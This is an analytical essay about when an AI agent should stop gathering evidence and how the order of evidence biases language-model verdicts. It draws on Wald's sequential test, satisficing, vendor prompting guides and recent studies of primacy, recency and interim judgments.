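These calculations estimate the value of one document at a time. During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald worked out a stopping rule for a whole sequence of observations. A US Navy captain, Garret Schyler, had complained that firing tests of a fixed length could be wasteful, because a seasoned officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one method was clearly better. Two statisticians, Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman, failed to solve the problem and took it to Wald. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a plan in which the investigator decides beforehand how much risk of each kind of error to accept, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough.

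In Wald's test, the agent keeps a running product of the likelihood ratios and compares it with two limits. The limits depend on a, the acceptable risk of blaming the release when it is not at fault, and b, the acceptable risk of clearing it when it is at fault. The agent blames the release if the product reaches about (1 − b)/a, clears it if the product falls to about b/(1 − a), and keeps reading while the product is between the two.

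The test's result depends heavily on these risks when the agent reads the eight documents in their original order. With both risks set at 15%, the limits are 5.7 and 0.18, and the agent wrongly blames the release after the second document, when the product is 8. With both at 10%, the limits are 9 and 0.11. The product of 8 is now just under the upper limit, so the agent keeps reading and clears the release when it reaches the log. With both at 5%, the limits are 19 and 0.05, and the agent finishes the folder without a verdict. It would then have to look elsewhere for evidence or abstain.

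*Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no test with error risks at least as low as those of Wald's sequential test needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) derived bounds on how much Wald's test saves compared with one of fixed length, for a noisy signal that drifts at an unknown rate. There, when the two possible drifts are equal and opposite and both risks are 5%, the standard formulas put the average length of Wald's test at about half that of the fixed one, though some runs take longer than the fixed test would.

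The guarantee doesn't fully apply to an agent reading a folder of documents. Wald and Wolfowitz compared tests that decide between two precisely stated hypotheses using observations of the same kind, each requiring the same effort. Documents differ in length and relevance, and an agent can choose which to open. The limits still roughly control errors if the ratios are right, but an agent that chooses its documents well could finish sooner than one that reads them in order.

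The economist Herbert Simon doubted that people could do such calculations in most real decisions. In the 1950s he described a simpler procedure, which he called satisficing. The person decides what would be good enough, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that qualifies. The person raises the standard if good options turn out to be easy to find and lowers it if they are scarce.

When an agent stops, and what it concludes, then depends mostly on its standard for an adequate explanation. If it accepts the first explanation that fits the alarm at 14:10, it will stop after two documents and blame the release. If the explanation must also fit the time when the errors began, the agent can't stop until it has opened the log and found that time. The second standard needs no probabilities, and the team can write it down before the agent starts. It also works better here than a confidence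 threshold of 85%, which the agent would already have passed. But somebody has to know in advance which facts an adequate explanation must cover, and nobody may know that for an unfamiliar kind of failure.

### Valuing a document nobody has opened

The main objection to stopping when further reading is no longer worthwhile is that the agent must estimate the value of something it hasn't read. We could calculate the log's value as 7.1 only because the example supplied the probabilities 0.02 and 0.8. A real agent has to guess those probabilities from a file name and whatever it knows about servers.

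If the agent can think of few other causes that would leave early errors in the log, it might put the second probability at 0.1 instead of 0.8. Early errors would then lower its odds only to 1.6, and it would still blame the release. The agent therefore estimates that reading the log has no value, skips it, and never finds out that the estimate was wrong.

Overconfidence has the same effect. With a ratio of 1/40, the log can change the verdict only if the odds are below 40, a probability of 97.6%. An agent that is wrongly 99% sure after two documents will conclude, correctly given its own numbers, that it needn't open the log. This is a serious problem for the position, because the agents that most need further evidence are also likeliest to calculate that they can do without it.

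Valuing documents one at a time can also mislead an agent whose probabilities are right. If the odds behind its verdict are 8 and each of four unread documents could at most halve them, no single document can change the verdict, so the agent gives each one no value and stops reading. Together, the four could lower the odds to 0.5 and reverse the verdict. To see this, the agent has to think several documents ahead, and the number of possibilities grows so fast that planning may take more computation than reading the documents.

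Defenders can reply that the agent doesn't have to rely on its own confidence. A team with records of past outages could count how often the server log overturned the first suspicion, which in the example would be about 11% of the time. A team that found a similar rate could have the agent open the log every time, however sure it is. The agent can also check part of a document before deciding whether to read the rest, for instance by searching the log for the first payment error. These remedies work for familiar tasks with a known list of documents, but they are much weaker for an open search, where the agent may not know that the decisive document exists. Experiments on when agents actually stop are needed to show how well they manage without such help.

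### What developers tell agents about when to stop

Developers sometimes tell agents to limit their reading. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for a model that OpenAI has since superseded, recommends "retrieval budgets", or stopping rules for search. Under its sample prompt, the model should answer an ordinary question from one broad search if the top results contain enough support. It should search again only for certain reasons, such as a missing required fact or date, a request for exhaustive coverage, or the need to read a particular document. It should not search again just to improve its phrasing or add examples.

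This is closer to satisficing than to Good or Wald, since the model checks whether it can answer and never estimates the value of another search. OpenAI suggests that it check after each result whether it can now answer the core request with useful evidence and citations. After two documents in the outage folder, an agent could well decide that it can, because it has a release record and an engineer's message to cite. The exception for a missing date would prevent this only if the agent recognised the time of the first error as a date it needed. OpenAI rightly adds that keeping the number of steps low must not take priority over correctness, but an agent that has settled on the release will already judge its answer to be correct.

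Later guidance from OpenAI puts less emphasis on limiting searches. *Using GPT-5.6* treats fewer tool calls as an improvement only when the final answer still meets the required standard. *Using GPT-6* has no retrieval budget, but it does limit repeated testing of code. Once the required tests pass, the model should run more only if new changes, failures or unresolved concerns justify them. This resembles the rule that a document is worth opening only if it could change the verdict.

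Anthropic's advice on the subject is mostly aimed at models that gather too much information. For Claude Opus 4.6, which explores a lot before it starts work, Anthropic recommends deleting instructions such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" and saying when a tool would help. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that on routine work at higher effort settings the model can collect more context than the task needs, and suggests the instruction "When you have enough information to act, act." It also notes that higher effort often produces excellent checking and the most rigorous output, so reading less may make the work less rigorous.

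The same guide contains a sample instruction that fits the outage almost exactly. Before the model restarts a system, deletes something or edits a configuration, it should check that the evidence supports that specific action, because a signal that looks like a known failure "may have a different cause". An agent that followed both instructions could report after reading two documents that the release was the likely cause, but it would need to look for something like the server log before rolling back the release.

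## Whether the order of evidence changes the verdict

Once the agent has the full text of all eight documents in the outage folder in its context, the order in which it read them should not affect its verdict under Bayes' rule, unless the order itself carries information. Order still affects the verdicts of many language models. The effect ranges from almost nothing to more than forty percentage points, and it favours early text in some experiments and late text in others.

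### Evidence order and option order

Papers on "position bias" often mix two problems. Evidence order is the order of the material a model judges, such as whether the log comes before or after the engineer's message. Option order is the order of the answers it can choose from, such as whether "the release" or "the payment provider" is listed first. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as separate tasks. Options are usually short and sit close to the question, while documents are long and come before it, so a model could handle one well and the other badly.

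The order of evidence can affect how an agent judges the documents it has read, and the order of options can affect which search result it opens and which suspect it names at the end.

### Overlooking a document because of its place

Researchers call the best-known effect of evidence order "lost in the middle". *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) describes how, when only one of many documents contains the answer to a question, models do best if that document comes first or last and worst if it is in the middle. In the outage case, a model that had the log in its context but failed to use it could do as badly as one that never opened it. The likelihood ratios of the other seven documents multiply to 4, so the model would put the release at 80% instead of 9%.

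Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested how the effect of a passage's position depends on input length. In six open models from 2024 and early 2025, with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, they placed a short relevant passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text and varied the total length from 6% of each model's window to all of it. Up to about half the window, the models did better when the passage was at the start (primacy) or end (recency) than in the middle. With longer inputs, accuracy for passages at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for passages at the end held up.

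This may explain why earlier experiments disagreed, since those with short inputs tended to find the middle weakest and some with 100,000 tokens or more did not. If the same proportion held in a million-token window, the change would come at roughly 1,250 pages, far more than eight documents would fill. However, Veseli and colleagues tested only much shorter inputs.

They also tested finding a fact separately from reasoning with it. In one item, a model reads that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian, and the retrieval question is whether Julie is. Depending on the model, reasoning answers were right 72% to 82% of the time when the retrieval answer was also right, and 35% to 52% of the time when it was not. When retrieval succeeded, the position of the passage affected the reasoning much less.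 So a large part of the order effect in this kind of task comes from failing to find the passage, which supports Anthropic's advice to have a model extract relevant quotations from a long document before it starts the task.

The order of evidence tends to affect better models less, but it can still affect them. *U-NIAH* (2025) tested models of the 2024 generation and reports that reversing the order of retrieved documents, so that the most relevant came last, cut scores by 17% and 11% for two small models but by only 4% and 0.4% for two with about ten times as many parameters. *BERAG* (2026) compares two generations of a Qwen model that answers questions about images using 20 documents. The older model did poorly when the right document was fifth to twelfth. The newer one was more accurate overall but still did clearly best when the right document was among the first four, a primacy effect.

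*BERAG* used 256 questions for this test, which may be too few to measure an order effect reliably. *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), a reproducibility study, repeated experiments on document position and context size with contemporary models. It drew many subsets of topics and showed that small sets can hide or exaggerate an order effect. It also replaced hand-placed documents with results from a real search system, which sometimes fails to return the right document. The effects of order and context size then depended strongly on search quality and on the model, so the study supports neither primacy nor recency as a general rule.

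### Weighing documents that disagree

A model that finds the log must still weigh it against the engineer's message. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a dataset for studying conflicts like this. It has 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that support one side or the other. The models tested included Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a light version of Gemini 2.5.

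To test whether order matters, Naphade gave models one document for each side, then swapped the order. Before reading, each model favoured one answer, and it kept that answer more often when the document supporting it came first. This primacy effect was small, with a difference of 3.5% for Llama-3.1-70B.

Repetition had a larger effect. Naphade gave models up to ten documents that all contradicted their initial answer. In some runs the documents were different, and in others they were paraphrases of a single one. The paraphrases reversed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 63% to 68% for the different documents. A paraphrase contains nothing new, so its likelihood ratio should be 1. An agent with the same weakness would become more confident that the release was to blame if three colleagues each saved a reworded copy of the engineer's message to the folder.

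The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because a language model wrote the paraphrases, while the different documents were paragraphs from the web, and one of the published examples is just a bibliography entry. Repetition also had less effect when the model started with a document on each side.

Naphade also asked the models to reason step by step after they had given an answer, and their probabilities moved by less than half a percentage point on average. These models seldom changed their verdicts after reasoning, but this result doesn't show whether reasoning before answering would have helped.

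Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, measured order effects more precisely in one small model, Google's Gemma 4-e4b. Each prompt contained two short texts that recommended different words, for example an official guideline in favour of "Agile" and a team update in favour of "Waterfall", and the model had to pick one. Fitch used 13 pairs of words and ten styles of wording. Fitch ran each pair in four versions, swapping which text came first and which word carried which label, so any bias towards a particular word cancelled out.

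The model favored the text it read first in all ten styles, but the size of the effect varied about fivefold. Moving a text from second place to first multiplied the odds of the model choosing its recommended word by about 1.4 in the weakest case and 5.9 in the strongest. The disagreement was the same in every style, so the difference came from wording alone. The effect was larger when the two texts were identical except for the recommended word.

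A source's label mattered more than its position. In the style with the cleanest comparison, presenting a word as the fresh update rather than the old guideline multiplied the word's odds by about 8, while putting it first multiplied them by 1.7. That is encouraging, because a newer instruction often should replace an older one, but it also means that a misleading heading can do more harm than a bad file order. Fitch warns against applying these results to long collections of documents. The test used 13 pairs of project-management terms, so the direction of the effects is better established than their sizes.

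An older experiment, reported in *On Psychology of AI* (2025), instead found a recency effect, in which later information counts for more. Versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rated pairs of job candidates from 1 to 5, with both candidates in a pair described by the same adjectives in a different order. Gemini gave the higher rating to the candidate whose good qualities came last in 59% of pairs, and to the one whose good qualities came first in 1.5%. The figures were 23% and 9.5% for ChatGPT, and 17.5% and 5% for Claude.

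### When an event happened and where the report appears

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) ran the broadest recent test, using 13 models and 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagree. Only the timing of the events should affect the verdict, so they varied it separately from the position of the reports in the prompt.

The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each model chose a particular answer. It covers the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios and leaves out two small Qwen models that often failed to give a valid answer.

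| Model | Effect of text order | Effect of event time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −43.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | −28.1 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −13.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −8.2 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.3 | 25.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −0.2 | 99.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1.0 | 87.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 5.7 | 58.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 14.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.8 | 32.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 39.4 | 17.0 |

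Opposite signs in the middle column mean that models leaned in opposite directions on the same material, so neither primacy nor recency describes them all. An average near zero could hide two large effects that cancel out, but not for GPT-6 Sol, because event time decided almost every choice regardless of text order. Among the three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, the order effect shrank with each version, from 43.7 points to 28.1 and then 8.2.

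A model can use evidence badly even if order doesn't affect its answers. Qwen3.8-27B nearly always identified which of two sources had the better accuracy record, yet swapping those records didn't change any of its choices. Order seems to matter mainly when the evidence is inconclusive. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the question, nearly all of the models in the table answered correctly at least 96% of the time.

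### Evidence that arrives in pieces

In most of these experiments, the model received all the evidence in one prompt, whereas an agent usually gets one document at a time. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) studied evidence that arrives gradually in a simpler setting. They showed language models, including GPT-4o, a growing set of points from an unknown curve and asked for predictions elsewhere on it. In different runs, the same points arrived most informative first, least informative first, or in random order.

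As a control, a Gaussian process received the same sequences. This statistical method estimates which curves fit the points and how uncertain to be between them. Its final state depends only on which points it has received, not on their order, so it reached the same final state every time, while the language models did not. Because the control had the same evidence, the difference must come from how the language models updated.

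The models' confidence fell as points came in and later recovered, and it fell sooner when the informative points arrived early, a pattern that is neither simple primacy nor simple recency. When the informative points arrived late, the models stayed confident for longer while hardly revising their predictions. An agent reading the outage folder in order is in a similar position, since the one document that should change its mind comes seventh. But GPT-4o is an old model, and Lei and Cooper asked for immediate numerical answers without written reasoning. A current agent that reasons between documents may do better.

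### Choosing from a list

Search tools return ranked lists, and the agent has to decide what to open, so the order of results influences which evidence it reads. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, studied this with AI agents that shop for people. They ran 7,000 sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort and compared them with field data on human shoppers.

The agents searched more widely than people did. Both were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, though the effect was weaker in agents, which also differed from people in inspecting the middle listings least. Position also affected which product the agents chose, mostly at lower reasoning effort. Higher effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one, so whoever sets an agent's effort level also affects how much it depends on the search engine's ranking.

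Wadi and Ma found a fairly mild order effect, but the effect can be much stronger with long lists. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), models chose which candidate materials to test next. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw the whole list at once, it picked mostly from near the beginning and almost never from beyond the first 100 places. Gemma 4 31B picked from a wider range. The skew was much smaller when the models chose within small batches, so batching would be a sensible way to show an agent the names of 80,000 logs.

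Option order can also affect the final verdict. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose between résumés, and between paint colours for a child's room. The models favoured the first option when the options were high-quality and the second when they were poorer. These models are now outdated, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the study's method is still useful.

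A model that always picks the first option may be breaking a tie, which does little harm, or it may have a real preference that the order overrides. Yin and colleagues illustrate the second case with two options worth 5 and 5.1, and a bonus of 0.2 for whichever comes first. The model always picks the first option, because 5.2 beats 5.1 when the worse option comes first and 5.3 beats 5 when the better one does, so it looks indifferent. With some random noise in each choice, the better option wins 62.5% of the time over both orders, which reveals the model's preference.

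Yin and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. At temperature zero, every model chose colours by position at least 98% of the time. At temperature one, a significant preference for one colour appeared in eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality level, so order had been overriding real preferences. The researchers had chosen pairs in which neither option always won, so order would decide fewer ordinary choices than these results suggest.

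Newer work also finds that order can make a model choose the worse option. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), all four models that compared pairs of résumés picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), reversing a pair of statements changed one model's choice about 9% of the time. Repeating identical requests changed it only 1.4% of the time, so randomness can't explain the difference. The model picked the second statement more often in one set of questions and picked the first and second about equally often in another.

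### Where the effects come from

Part of the explanation is how most language models process text. A model builds an internal representation of each token by drawing on other tokens, a process called attention. In decoder-only models such as GPT and Llama, causal masking restricts each token's representation to drawing on that token and earlier ones.

In the outage folder, the model therefore processes the release record first, without access to the other seven documents. When it processes the log, it has access to the release record and the engineer's message. Those earlier documents can affect how the model represents the log, but the log can't change how it represented them. Every later token can also draw on the early text, while the last document is available only to its own tokens and whatever the model writes next. This repeats in each of the model's layers, so early text has more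 ways to influence the answer.

Masking can't be the whole story, because it doesn't explain recency. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, argue that models also learn where useful information tends to be. Some training text requires a model to recall something from anywhere in a passage, and some requires only the last few words. To test this, they trained two GPT-2 models and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns:

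- When the task was to recall the whole list in any order, the models recalled it almost perfectly but tended to begin with the first items.
- When the task was to recall only the last few items, they favoured the end.
- When they had to learn both tasks together, the GPT-2 models did best at both ends and worse in the middle. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, although it now began from either end.

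The tendency to start at the beginning is odd, since the first task gave every noun equal importance. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that it came from processing the list in one direction, so they trained two other kinds of model on the same task. A recurrent network, which reads items one at a time and carries a summary forward, showed strong primacy. T5, an encoder-decoder model, has no causal mask in its encoder, so it can process each item in light of all the others, including later ones, before it starts to answer. It recalled all positions about equally well and was equally likely to begin anywhere.

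T5 differs from the others in more than its masking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but a further experiment supports the account. Decoder-only models often develop "attention sinks", in which some parts of the network put most of their attention on the first tokens, even when those carry little meaning. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed the primacy effect and damaged recall of the whole list, but barely affected recall of the last few items. Primacy and recency therefore seem to depend on partly different mechanisms.

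*Make Position Uninformative* describes mathematically how training can produce position effects. If the answer is equally likely to appear anywhere in the training data, the best possible reader ignores position. If it appears less often in early positions, position becomes evidence, and the best reader learns to discount early documents. A position effect can therefore be a reasonable habit that the model applies in the wrong setting. For example, trusting the top result makes sense when a search engine has sorted the list by relevance, but not when the files are in alphabetical order.

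### Adding text to the prompt

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change how three Qwen models used evidence. They left the scenarios unchanged and added one of four kinds of text to the prompt: irrelevant material of similar length, a prose restatement of the relevant facts, the same facts organised by source, or those organised facts plus a rule for weighing them. The table gives the remaining text-order effect in the two larger models, in percentage points.

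| Added text | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 26.7 |
| Irrelevant material | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Facts restated in prose | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Facts organised by source | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Organised facts and a weighting rule | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Most of the improvement came from adding irrelevant text, which is hard to explain as better reasoning. The extra text may have weakened a recency effect by separating the last report from the answer, but this is a guess. Restating the facts helped further. The weighting rule worked as intended, making both models' answers depend much more on which source had been reliable in the past, but it barely changed the order effect.

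In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, restating the facts increased the order effect by about 10 points, and irrelevant text increased it by about 18. A team that adds a restatement step because it helped one model should check that it also helps the model they use.

A more thorough solution removes order from the calculation. *BERAG* describes a system that considers each document separately, then combines the results, weighting each by how likely its document is to be the relevant one. Its accuracy was the same wherever the relevant document appeared in the sequence. This method suits questions that a single document can answer, but it would work less well for the outage, where the 13:40 errors matter only because another document gives the release time as 14:00.

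### Why the findings conflict

Some findings that appear to conflict could both hold for the same model. Naphade found primacy among documents, which mainly concerns the order of evidence, while *Can AI Judge You?* found recency among résumés, which concerns the order of options.

The remaining differences come from the model, the length of the input and the wording, and experiments have varied each of these while keeping the rest fixed. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same scenarios, and even two models from one family, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, leaned in opposite directions. Veseli and colleagues kept the model and the task the same, and primacy faded as the input grew. Fitch changed only the wording and got a fivefold range. A single figure for "the order effect in language models" would therefore mean very little, and a team can't safely infer its own agent's bias from a paper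 about another model.

Some studies measure whether a model finds a fact, while others measure which side it takes when two sources conflict. Lost-in-the-middle experiments usually place one useful document among many irrelevant ones. The outage folder is similar in that only the log is decisive, but the release record and the engineer's message point to the wrong answer, which irrelevant text does not.

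### What reading everything leaves unsolved

An agent that reads the whole folder before judging still reads the documents in some order, through a causal mask, and with whatever habits it learned in training. Similarly, late testimony still had too much influence on the mock jurors whom Costabile and Klein told to withhold judgment.

The order of evidence matters more in close cases. Suppose the order effects Fitch measured carried over to a verdict about the outage. In the style with the cleanest comparison, swapping two documents would change the verdict only if the evidence put the probability between about 43% and 57%. In the style with the strongest primacy, the range would be about 29% to 71%. Given the full outage folder, the release has a probability of 9%, so neither effect would change the verdict. Overlooking the log would matter far more, because it would raise the agent's estimate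 from 9% to 80%. For a small folder with one decisive document, making sure the agent has noticed that document is therefore more important than correcting a slight lean towards early or late text.

People who want agents to read everything first could also ask them to then extract the key facts, with dates and sources, before giving a verdict. Results from Veseli and colleagues and from the larger Qwen models suggest that this would help. Removing duplicates, as Naphade recommends, would guard against repetition.

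Naphade also recommends shuffling the documents. This keeps the agent from consistently favouring whichever document the file system lists first, but Yin and colleagues object that randomising the order only randomises which option benefits. Averaging the agent's verdicts over several orders can also fail, because a model that always picks the first option will produce a tie. Even so, if an agent blames the release in one order and clears it in another, the team knows not to act on either verdict yet.

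## What an early answer does to the reading that follows

The order of the evidence can change a model's verdict even if the model answers only once, after reading everything. An agent that judges along the way also gives earlier answers, which stay in its prompt while it reads on. Suppose the agent investigating the outage writes after two documents that the release is 89% likely to be the cause. It might stop reading too early. If it continues, it might hold on to its answer too firmly, as the committee behind the Third Circuit's instructions feared jurors would, or react too strongly to the log because it has just given the release a high probability. There is some evidence of all three problems in language models, and they need different remedies.

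### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn developed the belief-adjustment model, a theory of how people revise a view as evidence arrives. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, describes the case where people give an estimate after each item. In this model, they start from their current view and adjust it according to how strongly the new item supports or contradicts it. The higher their current belief, the more a given piece of contrary evidence lowers it. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) points out that a high belief also leaves less room for supporting evidence to raise it.

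In a simplified version, belief runs from 0 to 1 and each item has a strength s, also between 0 and 1:

after supporting evidence: new belief = old belief + s × (1 − old belief)

after contrary evidence: new belief = old belief − s × old belief

A reader who is 50% sure that the release is to blame sees a message that blames it and a log that clears it, each with a strength of 0.5. If the message comes first, belief rises to 75% and then falls to 37.5%. If the log comes first, belief falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%. The item read last has more influence in both cases, which is called a recency effect. Under Bayes' rule, two equally strong items on opposite sides would bring the reader back to 50% in either order.

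Under the formulas, order does not matter when both items support the claim. Two supporting items with strengths of 0.5 and 0.25 take the reader from 50% to about 81% in either order. When items conflict, the effect of order depends on how far apart they are. If the message and the log each had a strength of only 0.2, the two orders would end at 48% and 52%. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested these predictions in people. It found recency when the evidence conflicted, and stronger recency when the conflicting items were further apart in value. Recency persisted even after training meant to help people understand the task.

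In the model, people who judge only at the end instead combine the items into one impression and adjust once. With a short series of simple items, the first one tends to set the starting point, so Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy. If the items are long or complicated, they expected people to adjust after each one even when nobody asks for an estimate, which would again produce recency. In the murder case used by Qiao and Lagnado, people who judged piece by piece showed the predicted recency, but those who judged only at the end showed no primacy.

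If the model is right, a juror who has just called the defendant probably guilty should be more affected by the next defence witness, contrary to the usual worry about early answers. A rule against stating a view might also do little for a reader of long documents, who adjusts their view step by step anyway.

### Rating guilt once or twice

Bessis and colleagues tested this directly in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case began with the charges, followed by a block of incriminating evidence and a block of exonerating evidence, in either order. The model rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). It always gave a rating at the end, and in half the conditions it also gave one after the first block. Bessis and colleagues ran 720 separate trials for each combination of model and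 prompt.

The human figures come from *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025), in which judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and people with no legal training rated the same cases. About 120 participants gave 715 final ratings. The table shows average final ratings, and the order gap is the difference between the averages for the two orders.

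| Who rated | Ratings given | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Every gap is positive, so people and models all showed recency. An interim rating more than doubled the gap in people and in GPT-5.2, and increased it by almost half in GPT-4o. None of the three increases is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 for people and below 0.001 for each model). How much the interim rating widened the gap did not differ significantly between people and models.

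These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that giving an early answer makes people or models stick to it. If it did, people who rated guilt right after the incriminating block would have ended up more convinced of it than people who rated only once. They ended up less convinced, at 4.00 against 4.54, and GPT-5.2's final rating barely changed. An interim rating raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, from 3.54 to 4.24 when the incriminating block came first and from 4.77 to 6.04 when the exonerating block did. Sticking to an early view would have lowered the rating in the second case. Bessis and colleagues call this general rise a measurement bias and don't have a firm explanation for it.

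The interim rating made the model evaluate guilt, but it also added an exchange between the two blocks, and any question at that point might have had the same effect. Bessis and colleagues suggest testing this with a question unrelated to guilt.

They also tried telling the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to take its time and reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating with details from the case. None of these three instructions removed the order effect. The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's average gap by 0.32, from about 1.5. With GPT-5.2, the instruction to be ready to justify the rating increased the average gap by 0.39, roughly doubling it. That instruction and the legal-expert one also increased the effect of the interim rating on GPT-5.2. However, the models had to reply with only a number, so the prompts left them no room to reason in writing,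 which agents normally have.

This experiment is evidence against judging along the way, at least when the judgment is a bare number after each document. But the cases have no correct answer, so it shows that the procedure affects the models' judgments, not that an interim rating makes them less accurate. The effect in the newer model is also small. The interim rating widened GPT-5.2's gap by 0.37 on a scale that spans nine points. That might matter in a close case but would hardly matter in the outage, where one log is enough to answer most of the question.

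The human evidence isn't entirely consistent either. In the theft studies by Engel and colleagues, asking people partway through which verdict they favoured had no significant effect. Wojciechowski's participants gave a number instead, and that difference may matter.

In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found stronger positional biases in newer models than in their predecessors. They studied whether it matters if a reader updates during the evidence or only at the end, and in many models this timing affected primacy and recency differently than in people. Bessis and colleagues did find that the problem decreased from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, but they compared only those two models on one task, so the improvement may not be typical. The differences between models and people also make it risky to apply the belief-adjustment model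 to agents without testing it.

### Stopping at the first answer

Unlike a guilt rating, a diagnosis usually has a right answer. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built MINT, a benchmark of 1,035 multiple-choice medical cases. They split each case into pieces, such as the patient's age, the main complaint and the blood tests, and showed the pieces to 11 models one turn at a time, with an average of about nine turns per case.

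Fang and colleagues varied when the model learned the question. In the question-first version, the model saw the question and answer options at the start. They told it to wait if it had too little information, but it could answer at any turn and change its answer later. In the question-last version, the same pieces of the case arrived in the same order, but the question came only at the end, so the model could not answer early. They also gave each model the whole case at once for comparison.

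The table gives accuracy, in percent, for seven of the models on the largest set of cases, 600 from a collection called MedQA. The last column shows how often the model had not answered by the end of the question-first version.

| Model | Whole case at once | Question last | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question first: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 95.0 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 0.8 |
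| o4-mini | 95.3 | 94.8 | 76.3 | 93.6 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 86.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 0.2 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3 | 79.0 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.3 | 75.6 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3 | 50.2 | 36.2 | 29.8 | 27.2 |

First answers were much less accurate than answers given after the whole case, and Fang and colleagues present this gap as the main harm of answering too soon. Across the benchmark, more than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. But a first answer rests on less evidence, so it would be less accurate even if the model reasoned perfectly. Comparing the final answer with the question-last answer is a better test of whether an early answer distorts later reading, because the model has seen all the evidence in both cases but could answer along the way only in the first.

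For GPT-5-mini, that difference is negligible (94.8% against 95.0%). About 23.5% of its first answers were wrong, and it later corrected about 85% of those. It replaced a right answer with a wrong one in only 1.7% of cases. An agent built on this model would have lost 18 points of accuracy if it had stopped at its first answer, but almost nothing if it had answered early and kept reading. GPT-OSS-20B even did slightly better when it was given the question from the start.

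Med42-v2-70B, a model specialised for medicine, did end up less accurate with the question first. Its final score was 68.3%, almost 11 points lower than with the question last. It had also answered nearly every case from the question alone, before reading any facts about the patient. It later corrected more than half of its wrong guesses, but many remained after it had read the whole case.

As Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, read more, its accuracy fell from 36.2% to 29.8% because it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. It would have done better to keep its first answers, and it did far better, at 50.2%, when it couldn't answer until the end.

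MINT therefore supports different positions for different models. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini revised well, which is a good argument for letting them judge provisionally. For Med42-v2-70B and Qwen2.5-3B, MINT favours reading everything first. It also shows how much an agent can lose by stopping at the first answer that seems good enough, although it doesn't test an agent that stops according to a careful rule.

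#### Models that never answered

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a final accuracy of 93.2%, yet it gave no final answer in 21.7% of cases. These add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy must cover only the cases it answered. If a missing answer counts as wrong, its accuracy falls to about 73%. MedGemma-27B falls from 76.4% to about 38% and Qwen2.5-3B from 29.8% to about 22%, while GPT-5-mini falls only to about 94%. In the question-last version, these models almost always answered, so the same correction changes little.

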